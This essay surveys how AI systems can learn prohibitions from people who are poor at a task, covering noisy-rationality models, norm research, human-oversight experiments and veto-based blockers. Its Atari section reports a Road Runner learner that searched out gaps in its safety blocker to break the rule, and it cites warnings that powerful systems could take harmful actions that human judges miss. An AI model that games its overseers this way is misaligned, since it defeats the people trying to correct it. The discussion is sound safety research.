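# Learning prohibitions from people who cannot demonstrate expert performance

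## Prohibitions, goals and demonstrations

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a behaviour from records of how people act instead of from hand-written rules. Most methods assume that the people are good at the task. The problem is harder when they are bad at it but know quite well what must not happen along the way. A machine that learns from them should follow their prohibitions without copying their clumsiness, but the usual methods do not separate the two.

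For example, a town wants a small wheeled robot to carry parcels from a depot to people's doors, and volunteers teach it by steering it by remote control. The volunteers plan routes badly. They double back, stick to streets they know, and miss short cuts. But they know where the robot must not drive, such as across the schoolyard. The three routes from the depot to the library take 15 minutes by the market street, 12 by the canal path, and 8 across the schoolyard. The volunteers always take the market street.

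The volunteers are the *demonstrators*, the people whose behaviour or judgments the learner trains on. Their *task skill* is how well they achieve the goal, regardless of whether they keep to the limits. A *state* is everything about the situation that matters for the next decision, such as the robot's position and the traffic around it. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as turning left. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions from depot to door. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* is a number that scores how well the task is going (here, minus one for every minute on the road). *Reinforcement learning* searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy that makes the total reward large.

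A *constraint* rules out certain states or actions, or puts a ceiling on some cost. With r for reward, c for cost and d for the ceiling, the robot's problem is to

maximise E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d,

where E is the expected value and the sums run over the states s and actions a of a trajectory. Let c be 1 in the schoolyard and 0 elsewhere, and set d to 0. The robot may then never enter the schoolyard, and the best policy left is the canal path, which beats the volunteers by three minutes although none of them ever showed it.

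### Copying the act, or guessing the aim

The robot, however, is given the volunteers' trajectories rather than r and c. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides methods for using such data into those that copy the behaviour and those that infer the objective behind it.

*Imitation learning*, in the narrow sense of copying, treats each recorded moment as a pair of state and action and fits a policy that gives the recorded actions a high probability. An early success was ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project of the late 1980s in which a small neural network learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. In the robot's records, it always goes straight on at the corner where the canal path branches off, so the copy does too. The copy also keeps out of the schoolyard, as the town wanted, but nothing in it distinguishes avoiding the schoolyard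 from not taking the canal path. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the field in terms of "proficient" agents and state that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform the expert.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the same trajectories and looks for a reward that would explain them; ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy for that reward. A person's aims may be better than their driving, but their low skill usually distorts the inferred reward too. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, attribute this to the standard criterion, which favours a reward under which the demonstrations look nearly optimal. To make fifteen minutes on the market street look nearly optimal, the method has to infer some reward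 for being there, perhaps a bonus for passing shops. A robot that maximises this reward will keep going past the shops indefinitely.

Brown and colleagues added information by ranking poor demonstrations from worst to best, then trained a reward function to reproduce the ranking. The resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. But somebody has to supply the ranking, and a volunteer who has never thought of the canal path has no trajectory along it to rank.

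### The noisy-rationality model

Many methods soften the assumption of near-perfect behaviour with a formula that also goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person produces a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) is

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ exp(β R(τ′)),

where the sum runs over all the trajectories τ′ the person could have taken. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best trajectory. Suppose a volunteer is choosing between the two permitted routes, three minutes apart. With β at 0.1 per minute the canal path has a probability of 57 per cent, and with β at 1 it has 95 per cent.

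*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the formula above by assuming that a person settles for a result within some margin of the best, and then finding the probability distribution that assumes nothing further about them. Each size of margin gives exactly one β. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still uses the model and describes it as capturing an inability to optimise the true reward. So β is a crude, one-number measure of task skill.

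The formula's crudeness becomes clear when the learner uses it to infer rewards from choices. Suppose the canal path is three minutes better under the true reward, the market street is better by the same amount under a false one, and the volunteers take the market street on all ten deliveries. Each delivery multiplies the odds in favour of the false reward by exp(3β), so ten multiply them by exp(30β). That is about ten trillion to one if the learner assumes β = 1, and about twenty to one if it assumes β = 0.1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, and recommends erring towards a low β. That is sensible advice, but even at β = 0.1 the learner in this example still favours the false reward.

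The noisy-rationality model treats errors as independent, but people's errors are often habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days running. If the reward is known and fixed, the model still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day, because it doesn't use past choices to predict later ones. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same exponential formula to whole policies instead of single trajectories, so observing a habit raises the predicted probability that it will continue. Their model predicted human play in a cooperative cooking game far better than the standard model did. However, it takes the person's reward as given, and here the robot's reward is what has to be learned.

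There is one more thing to read off the formula. Put the schoolyard back among the options, keep β at 1, and the model gives it a probability of 98 per cent. The volunteers never go there. Constraint inference, the attempt to work out unstated prohibitions from rewarding acts that people leave undone, starts from gaps of this kind. (The canal path leaves a gap too, a smaller one, and nobody has forbidden it.)

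### Language models as imitators

The same vocabulary covers programs that write. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the finished text. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a *logit*, a number of any size and either sign, and a step called *softmax* turns the logits z into probabilities:

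p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The formula is the noisy-rationality one, with a logit in place of βR. Dividing all the logits by a *temperature* below 1 acts like raising β and gives the most likely token a larger share. Basic training raises the probability of whichever token a person actually wrote next. It is therefore imitation learning on a very large scale, and one would expect it to pass on the writers' weaknesses.

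Demonstrators' skill limits an imitator less than the robot example suggests. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that an exact imitator of a group scores the group's average, which cannot exceed the best member's score. Low-temperature sampling can lift this limit because it works like a majority vote. They trained models on written records of chess games, leaving out all players above a certain rating. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500 when sampled at a temperature near zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in the data.

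A vote helps when people make different mistakes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated a hundred sources that each had only a fifth of the facts right, with the errors scattered at random. A model trained on them answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly, but they add that real non-experts tend to have the same misconceptions. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, instead infer each demonstrator's expertise in each state and give more weight to the better ones. The resulting policy can outperform even the best demonstrator. Either method will correct the route if each volunteer takes a wrong turn at a different corner, but neither will find the canal path if no volunteer has ever noticed it, because they will all vote for the market street and none will be an expert.

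### Prohibitions, prescriptions and preferences

The volunteers can still teach the rule against driving through the schoolyard, which is different in kind from a choice of route. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, has studied this difference with several groups of co-authors. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. This demand separates a norm from a *preference*. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they do not require others to do so. Similarly, the volunteers may like the market street, but they would not scold a colleague for using the canal path, as they would for driving through the schoolyard.

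Norms come in two main kinds. A *prescription* requires someone to do something, such as ring the bell on arrival. A *prohibition* rules out an act or outcome without specifying what to do instead. According to Malle, Bello and Scheutz, prescriptions generate goals in planning, while prohibitions stop the pursuit of a goal when it runs into a forbidden act or outcome. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) recommends designing rewards to penalize violations of prohibitions and give nothing for compliance. A robot complies with countless prohibitions at any moment, so rewarding compliance would make its reward grow without end.

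A prohibition leaves the choice among permitted acts open, so a learner can obey its teachers and still do better than they do. "Take the market street" fixes the route and the fifteen minutes it takes, whereas "Keep out of the schoolyard" removes one route and lets the learner choose the best of the others. If the demonstrators themselves keep to the limits, their policy is one of the permitted policies, so the best permitted policy is at least as good as theirs. This argument holds only if the limits are correct and the reward comes from somewhere other than the demonstrators' routes.

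It also treats prohibitions as all or nothing, which is not always how people speak of them. The four studies in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* found wide agreement on an order of severity from "frowned upon" through "unacceptable" to "forbidden". A cost with a ceiling can express such grades, unlike a plain list of banned places.

Prohibitions can be hard to collect. When people comply with one, there is typically nothing to see, as Malle, Bello and Scheutz note, and asking people about prohibitions has difficulties too. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a beach, and gave them a minute to list norms for each. People who listed what one is not allowed to do produced about five entries per scene. Those who listed what one is supposed to do produced more than six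 and agreed with one another more. In a second experiment, people judged candidate acts one at a time. They took about 1.5 seconds to confirm a prohibition that belonged to the scene, against 1.1 seconds for a prescription, and they confirmed 83 per cent of these prohibitions, against 95 per cent of the prescriptions.

Malle, Austerweil and colleagues favour the explanation that a scene brings its prescriptions to mind directly, whereas a prohibition comes to mind only when someone considers the prohibited act. If that is right, a volunteer who lists forbidden places on the first morning will leave some out, and will be more likely to think of the school gate on seeing the robot turn towards it. The experimenters used ordinary, mostly harmless scenes, and they acknowledge that dangerous settings may bring more prohibitions to mind.

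### Learning what not to do as a problem of its own

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed splitting the problem of teaching human values to machines into learning what to do and learning what not to do. Part of his reason was that ordinary AI research would keep improving what systems can do. He argued that catastrophe comes when a system does not know what it must not do, so safety work should focus on teaching it that. People would stay in charge of the overall direction and use AI systems as tools.

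He also thought that a machine could learn to follow norms more easily than it could learn human values in full. Values are hard to define, and people do not fully know their own, but they are fairly good at learning the norms of their society. Children learn not to litter and not to take other people's things, which shows that the problem has a solution. Examples of norms are plentiful, so researchers can check how well present systems follow them. People also already rely on norms to manage one another. A cleaner's contract does not mention the vases, but everyone expects the cleaner not to break them on purpose, because unwritten norms cover what the contract leaves out. Shah did not claim that following norms was easier than other routes to safety.

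At the time he could cite little work on learning prohibitions. Existing proposals, such as penalties on a system's overall impact, had researchers define in advance what the system should not do. He acknowledged two difficulties. A capable system that pursues a goal may find new ways around a rule. Following norms is also not obviously an optimisation problem, which makes it awkward for a field whose methods nearly all optimise something.

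Someone who replied to the proposal pointed out that "norms" combines three separate ideas: norms are mostly prohibitions, they don't fully specify behaviour, and they belong to groups rather than single agents. Shah agreed that researchers could study each alone, and gave learned constraints as an example for the first, but he was more hopeful about research that addressed all three together. The delivery robot example involves the first two ideas and hardly any of the third, because the robot has a short list of places to avoid, can take many routes that avoid them, and is the only machine on the road.

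## Why someone can know the limits of a task they cannot do

The volunteers walk past the canal path every day without noticing that it would save the robot three minutes, yet any of them would shout if it turned in at the school gate. The case for learning prohibitions from such people rests on four premises:

1. Recognising that an act crosses a limit takes less knowledge than choosing the best act.
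2. The crossing is visible while there is still time to prevent it.
3. The limit does not rest on facts that only experts know.
4. Saying "no" carries no information about how to do the task, so it carries no bad technique either.

If all four assumptions are true, people with little skill at a task can supply its limits, and the skill can come from another source. The assumptions seem reasonable in the schoolyard case but fail in others. People allow harmful acts when they cannot foresee the harm or do not know what makes the act harmful, and they block good acts when they say "no" to whatever looks odd.

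### Judging one act and finding the best one

A volunteer can object to the schoolyard by looking at one turn, but finding the best route requires thinking of the possible routes and comparing them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training language models, explains that judging a candidate is generally easier than producing a good one because it doesn't require searching a large space of possibilities. Anyone who can judge can in principle also produce, by proposing candidates and testing each, so the difference is the amount of searching required.

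How much easier it is to check a task than to do it varies. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) gives the example of a hash function, which scrambles an input into a short code. Checking the code may be no easier than computing it. Finding an input that produces a given code can be extremely hard, but checking a proposed input takes only one computation.

A chess novice who knows how the pieces move can see that someone has moved a bishop like a rook, because checking this takes only the rules and the board, but will miss a blunder that loses the queen three turns later. The blunder is bad only because of the opponent's replies, and finding those replies is a large part of playing chess well. So someone who cannot do a task can still know the limits that they can check by looking at the act itself. This does not extend to "don't make bad moves", which is a goal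 phrased as a prohibition.

Experiments in which people both answer questions and judge other people's answers find a smaller gap in accuracy between the two than one might expect. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates answer multiple-choice exam questions in some rounds and, in others, choose an answer after reading two other people's worked solutions. Reading the solutions raised accuracy from 66 to 82.5 per cent in school mathematics and by 7 to 15 points on four other tasks. But each judge could draw on two other people's work. A majority vote among five answerers did about as well as one judge, better on two tasks and slightly worse on three, so much of the gain may come from pooling answers.

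Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, showed each grader one solution at a time. Their 195 American adults solved 81 per cent of the school-level word problems. As graders, they correctly judged 83 per cent of the flawless solutions, 80 per cent of those with bad reasoning and a wrong answer, and 75 per cent of those with bad reasoning and a right answer. Grading was thus about as accurate as solving for the first two groups and less accurate for the third, though it still took less time. When the flaw was a missing step, the graders did little better than chance.

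AI models showed a much larger reversal in the same study. All nine solved at least 94 per cent of the problems but caught between 25 and 83 per cent of the flawed solutions that ended in the right answer. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' tendency to work out the answer and check that the solution's final answer matches.

The premise is harder to defend when people judge work that is beyond them. When Wen and colleagues gave the graduates an English exam meant for university students of the language, they scored 34 per cent. They scored 67 per cent after reading answers from a large AI model, but the model scored 66 per cent by itself, so they could have done almost as well by agreeing with it every time. They improved more on a smaller model, scoring 59 per cent with its answers compared with the model's 52 per cent alone.

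Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this kind of deference by asking 192 lay people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants were right 55 per cent of the time at first, and 71 per cent after questioning a language model whose own answers were right 75 per cent of the time. The odds they gave the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 on average when it was right, and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped people when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

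These models are old and weak by present standards, which probably makes the result more worrying. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that its judges had probably succeeded in part because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Still, most of these tasks required people to give the correct answer, which is more demanding than stating a prohibition.

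### Harm that can still be stopped

A passenger who has never learned to drive can still shout when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The shout helps because the driver can still brake in time. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, call a harm *locally avoidable* if changing course just before it happens would prevent it. They had people block a program's unacceptable moves in Atari games and chose only locally avoidable harms, so the overseers needed no skill at the games.

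Other harm is non-local, meaning that by the time anyone can see it coming, it is too late to prevent. Saunders and colleagues give the example of losing a point in Pong, a simple video version of table tennis. Just before the ball goes past, it is often too late to save the point, because the player made the decisive error hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, the delivery robot could leave the depot with a weak battery and stop twenty minutes later on a railway crossing. The volunteer who sees it slow down on the rails cannot do anything by remote control. To prevent this, the volunteer would have had to forbid the robot from leaving the depot, but that departure looked like every other one.

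A state is *lost* if every sequence of actions from it ends in the harm. The act to forbid is the one that takes the robot into a lost state. If the harm comes one step later, the volunteer only has to picture the next moment. If it comes n steps later and the robot has three possible actions at each step, the volunteer has to know that all 3ⁿ continuations end badly. That is 3 continuations for one step, about 59,000 for ten, and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for a hundred.

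Nobody goes through them one by one. A skilled player recognises lost positions from experience, but that experience is the task skill that the overseer was supposed not to need. The chess blunder is an example of this. Sometimes an expert can help an unskilled overseer by finding an early sign and turning it into a rule that anyone can check at the depot door, such as "never leave with less than half a charge", but someone still has to know enough to write that rule.

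Locally avoidable harm also leaves little time to act. Sun and Hua (2019), in *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, measured this time as a "hazard window", which runs from when a driver could first detect a hazard to when evasive action would come too late. The windows in their film clips of city driving lasted from 2 to 4.5 seconds. Drivers clicked a mouse when they noticed a hazard, and the 40 novices responded to fewer hazards, and more slowly, than the 35 experienced drivers.

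Several earlier studies that Sun and Hua cite found that novices looked at a hazard about as soon as experienced drivers did. The novices then took longer to respond, perhaps because they needed more evidence before calling the situation dangerous. So our passenger may well shout too late even after seeing the pedestrian in time.

In *Hazard Perception and Prediction test*, Castro, Muela and colleagues (2020) come closest to testing whether a passenger who cannot drive can recognise danger. They showed 79 people in Granada clips that cut to black just as a hazard began to develop. On clips filmed from a car, the 30 people without a driving licence reported seeing an average of 6.7 hazards out of 10, against 8.4 for experienced drivers. They also rated the danger lower, at 3.9 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale. The experienced drivers were on average 17 years older, so driving experience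 may not account for the whole difference. In a second round, participants received feedback and watched what happened next, and the average score for driving clips across all groups rose from 6.9 to 8.6. Some of this gain may come from practice, but it suggests people can learn to spot hazards much faster than they can learn to drive.

Seeing two thirds of the hazards is a good result for someone who cannot drive, but it is not enough if that person is the only safeguard. Adding more passengers will help only if they miss different hazards. *Game-based situation awareness training for child and adult cyclists* notes that hidden hazards, such as a vehicle approaching behind parked cars, are especially hard for children to notice, so three children in the back seat may all miss the same one.

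### Limits that rest on expert facts

A patient might read an account of a medicine's effects that is correct but omits its dangerous interaction with another medicine they take. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, points out that people can detect a false statement when it contradicts something else, but an omission gives them no sign that anything is missing.

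*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) develops a general theory of this limit from the single assumption that a judge's output depends on the input only through what the judge perceives. If safe and dangerous advice look the same to a patient, the patient will refuse both equally often. To refuse nine out of ten dangerous prescriptions, the patient would have to refuse nine out of ten safe ones too. Trying harder does not help, because the patient lacks the information that separates the two.

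Similarly, a layperson who reads computer code can see whether a web page works, but a security flaw usually does not stop it from working. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a benchmark in which attackers could exploit roughly half of the AI-written server programs that worked correctly. It also cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who did not, and were more likely to think it was secure.

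In *Broken by Default* (2026), AI models reviewed code that they had written themselves and that contained mathematically proven flaws. They identified 70 of 89 programs as vulnerable, although they had not avoided the flaws while writing. Judging was easier than doing in this case, but only for a judge that already had the expert knowledge.

In medicine, beginners can agree with experts about which advice is better but disagree about which statements are false. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers from physicians and a chatbot to 70 requests for advice on drug treatment. Evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level all preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97 per cent of cases. The beginner found false statements in 46 per cent of the chatbot's answers, the expert in 56 per cent and, oddly, the advanced evaluator in only 33 per cent. On a scale where 1 is perfect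 agreement, the evaluators scored 0.94 for preferences and 0.49 for false statements. A learner that needs prohibitions depends on judgments about what is wrong, where the evaluators agreed less.

People without such training do worse. The 300 non-experts in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) could not effectively tell a doctor's answers from an AI model's, and they trusted inaccurate ones. *But it sounded confident* also found that users did not always recognise unsafe advice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters' harm scores for the same dangerous content shifted by up to 100 points when only the wording changed. The raters seem to have been scoring how a request sounded.

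Experts do not provide a fixed standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers about mental health. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a firm limit would be most desirable. Interviews suggested that they differed on how much risk was acceptable and how directive an answer should be.

None of this rules out lay people as a source of medical limits. A patient who has read "no alcohol" on the packet can enforce that rule without knowing any pharmacology, because an expert has already turned the pharmacology into a public rule. Patients have more trouble with harms that no label warns about. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Paul Christiano (2016) accepted a human judge for weak AI systems but warned that a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a person. He proposed making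 the judge a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system in training. Without something like that, experts would fail to recognize some harmful actions, just as patients do when the packet has no warning.

### What a "no" tells the learner

Taken literally, the claim that a "no" carries no information about the task is false. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from specialists who can rule out an answer without knowing the right one, like a cardiologist who can say only that the illness is not a heart disease. Each question has K possible answers and goes to a randomly chosen specialist, who judges a single option. Let q be the share of ruled-out options that an AI system avoids choosing. An unbiased estimate of the system's accuracy A is then

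A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and a system that avoids 90 per cent of the ruled-out ones, the estimated accuracy is 70 per cent. On a question with K options, K − 1 different "no"s identify the correct answer because they rule out all the others. Matching the precision of n correct answers takes n(1 + (K − 2)/A) "no"s, which is nearly 4n in this example. Yin and colleagues also used such judgments to guide an automatic search for better AI systems, and the systems improved. People can therefore teach some skill at multiple-choice tests just by saying which answers are wrong.

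A single "no" gives much less information when there are thousands of possible acts, as there are for most robots. The argument also works with a weaker premise, that a correct "no" does not favour one permitted act over another. Suppose the delivery robot currently takes the market street with probability 50 per cent, the canal path with 30 and the schoolyard with 20. If the volunteers rule out the schoolyard and the robot rescales the rest, it takes the market street with 62.5 per cent and the canal path with 37.5, so the ratio between them is still five to three. Training on a demonstration of the market street would have shifted that ratio towards the market street, which is the slower route.

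A person's prohibitions can still convey some of their own technique. In the scheme that Saunders and colleagues propose, a person who blocks an act also substitutes a safe one, which is a small demonstration and reflects any clumsiness the person has. It also matters which acts people object to. Yin and colleagues' method requires the ruled-out option to be chosen at random from the wrong answers, and the way they assign specialists ensures this. Volunteers object wherever they happen to be looking, and they may object to an act because they could not manage it themselves.

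### Good moves that people forbid

A mistaken "no" can pass on bad technique directly. If a volunteer stops the robot at the canal path because nobody ever drives there, the robot learns the volunteers' oversight as a prohibition.

The best-known example of a good but unfamiliar move comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where strong players conventionally would not. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind later reported that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand.

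An overseer who blocked only illegal moves would have allowed move 37. A complete beginner told to block bad moves would probably have allowed it too, because they have no idea what a normal move looks like. The person most likely to block it is someone who has learned the conventions and trusts them, which includes some very good players. Over-prohibition therefore comes from treating what is usual as required, and does not simply increase as skill falls. To check for it, one can use the distinction between norms and preferences and ask the overseer whether they would blame a competent player for the move or only be surprised by it.

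People sometimes fault good work. In the study by Sun and colleagues, graders marked down about 17 per cent of the flawless solutions. If an overseer wrongly stopped unfamiliar but harmless steps at that rate, and independently each time, only about 16 per cent of faultless ten-step plans would get through without being stopped. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports a more extreme result from a test designed to be hard. Ten volunteers read transcripts and judged whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to work. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 compliant responses.

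A limit may rule out something useful even when people state it clearly and enforce it correctly. Saunders and colleagues forbade their program to shoot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, although one possible strategy is to shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it. The program did not seem to use that strategy, so the ban did not lower its score, but it might have lowered the score of a better player.

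Missing a limit can be worse than forbidding something by mistake. If the volunteers wrongly ban the canal path, the robot only has to go back to the market street, and it can still match them as long as they never forbid what they do themselves. There is no such guarantee if they miss a limit, so it is reasonable to accept some excess caution where the possible harm is serious. But if volunteers forbid everything unfamiliar, the robot will never be faster than they are. A volunteer with doubts about the canal path should say "no" if the robot might knock a child into the water, but allow it if the only objection is that nobody goes that way.

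## Stopping the learner before it crosses a limit

A volunteer who sees the delivery robot turn in at the school gate can press a stop button. This prevents an accident and produces a training example showing that the action was unacceptable in that state. A *veto* is a person's act of stopping the learner before it does something unacceptable. With enough recorded vetoes, a program can learn to stop the robot in the person's place. Saunders and colleagues used this method in their Atari experiments. Later researchers have tried to collect vetoes more safely and with less human effort, and to learn more from each one.

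### From a person's veto to an automatic one

In this scheme, the person checks every action before it takes effect. When the learner proposes action a in state s, the person can accept it, in which case it goes ahead and the learner receives its usual reward. Otherwise the person substitutes a safe action a*, and the learner receives a penalty r* instead of the reward. Either way, the computer stores s, a and the person's decision. The person should block only actions that would be unacceptable under any circumstances, even from a beginner. For example, the person should let a car that is still learning drive slowly but stop it from hitting pedestrians.

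The *blocker* is a classifier trained on the stored verdicts. It takes a state and a proposed action and gives a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means the person would probably have blocked the action. Once the blocker does well on verdicts it was not trained on, it permanently replaces the person. The learner gets its reward from the game throughout, so the person teaches it the limits but almost nothing about how to play.

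The exception is the substitute action, which Saunders and colleagues kept very simple. In Pong the substitute was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the learner's own action without the shot. In Road Runner the learner had to choose again.

Someone also has to choose the score above which the blocker stops an action. Suppose the delivery robot proposes 1,000 turns, ten of which lead into the schoolyard. With the threshold at 0.5, the blocker might stop nine of the ten, along with 20 harmless turns. At 0.1, it might stop all ten, but also 150 harmless turns, perhaps including the one onto the canal path. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the learner can make progress. This approach is cautious, but it doesn't predict how many harmful actions the blocker will miss.

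### The Atari experiments

Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They slowed the games down and watched every frame for about 4.5 hours, then the blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. In each game, the overseers forbade one locally avoidable harm. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game but makes a simple test. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, it was losing a life on the first level.

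Without oversight, the learner crossed the limit more than ten thousand times in each game. With the scheme, it never crossed it in Pong or Space Invaders, and it still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. The Pong blocker also worked, without retraining, on several other learners, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. People can therefore teach a limit once and have it enforced on learners they have never watched, at least when the limit is as simple as a strip of the screen.

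Saunders and colleagues compared this with a learner that received the penalties but was free to act after the first phase. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the most reward the learner could get in an episode, so it could never gain by crossing the limit. The learner still crossed the limit at a low rate that did not seem to be falling to zero.

In Pong, the learner kept attempting forbidden actions because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a neural network learned earlier. Once the learner avoids the forbidden zone, it stops getting penalties for entering it, and further training can overwrite what those penalties taught it. Even after the learner had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers froze the network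 and made it always take its most probable action. A separate blocker avoids this problem because it does not change while the learner trains.

Road Runner was harder because the learner could raise its score by breaking the prohibition. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the blocker kept deaths low for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the learner began running along the top of the screen and waiting in the right-hand corner for the coyote to kill it. The blocker failed to prevent these deaths, presumably because that position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight.

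The researchers spent twenty minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Much of the failure had therefore come from the overseers' mistakes, and the learner's trial and error had in effect been a search for the gaps those mistakes left.

### Putting a ceiling on missed harms

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, replace the hand-set threshold with one that comes with a guarantee. A person watches a robot's runs and stops each one that becomes unsafe, which yields N stopped states. The method measures the distance from each stopped state to its nearest neighbour among the others, sorts these distances from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position

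k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. From then on, an alarm sounds whenever the robot comes within that distance of any stopped state. On average it misses at most a share ε of the runs that the person would have stopped. The proof uses the fact that a new stopped state is equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones.

With 25 stopped runs and ε at 0.2, k is 21. Since k cannot exceed N, the lowest ceiling 25 stops can support is 1/26, or about 4 per cent. A ceiling of one in a thousand requires 999 stops. A lower ceiling causes more false alarms, which Feldman and colleagues reduce by also considering how close the robot is to states from safe runs.

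They tested the alarm on a simulated quadcopter, using collisions in place of a person's decisions to stop it. The original control program crashed in 52 per cent of its demonstration runs. With the alarm, which went off often, there were no collisions in 50 test runs. But the guarantee covers only a robot that keeps behaving as it did when the person watched it. The Road Runner learner kept changing its behaviour until it found a gap, so a ceiling calculated at the start would not have held.

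### The labour of waiting for mistakes

The blocker needs examples of forbidden acts, and the overseer has to wait for the learner to attempt them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs for one observation, N is the number of forbidden attempts that the blocker needs to see, and ρ is the number of observations for each such attempt. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives a little under four and a half hours.

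A learner attempts forbidden acts often at first, but rarely once it has begun to avoid them. When the Pong learner reached that point, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such a learner would have taken 110 days. The researchers also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from. A learner of that time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and watching it would take a person at least a year.

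Vetoes can also keep the learner from reaching other places where an overseer would need to veto its actions. When an overseer blocked the Space Invaders learner from shooting its left-hand barrier, the learner stayed at the left edge of the screen and rarely went near the other two barriers. Waiting for it to move would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes with it in the middle or on the right.

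### Vetoes on imagined behaviour

Much of this waiting and all of the danger arise because the learner has to approach a limit in the real world before anyone can object. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) let people object to imaginary behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model to predict the result of each action. The model is used to generate hypothetical trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A classifier learns from these labels, and a planner uses it to choose real actions.

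ReQueST looks for the trajectory τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here p(τ) is the trajectory's plausibility under the model, J(τ) estimates how useful the person's labels would be, and λ sets the balance between the two. J has four versions. The first favours steps on which several copies of the classifier disagree, and the second favours steps unlike any that the person has labelled. The third favours steps with a high predicted reward, which reveals tricks like the wait in the top corner before a real learner finds them. The fourth favours steps with a low predicted reward, so the person sees many harmful acts without having to wait for them.

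In one test, which used labels from simulated users, a program had to cross a square to a goal and avoid a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the program never entered the trap. Comparison methods, which could get labels only for places already visited, recognised none of the unsafe states and failed 75 per cent of the time. Reddy and colleagues had deliberately placed the training start far from the trap, which favours a method that can get labels for imagined states. ReQueST also needs a model of the world, which they trained on random exploration, and this can itself lead into unsafe states.

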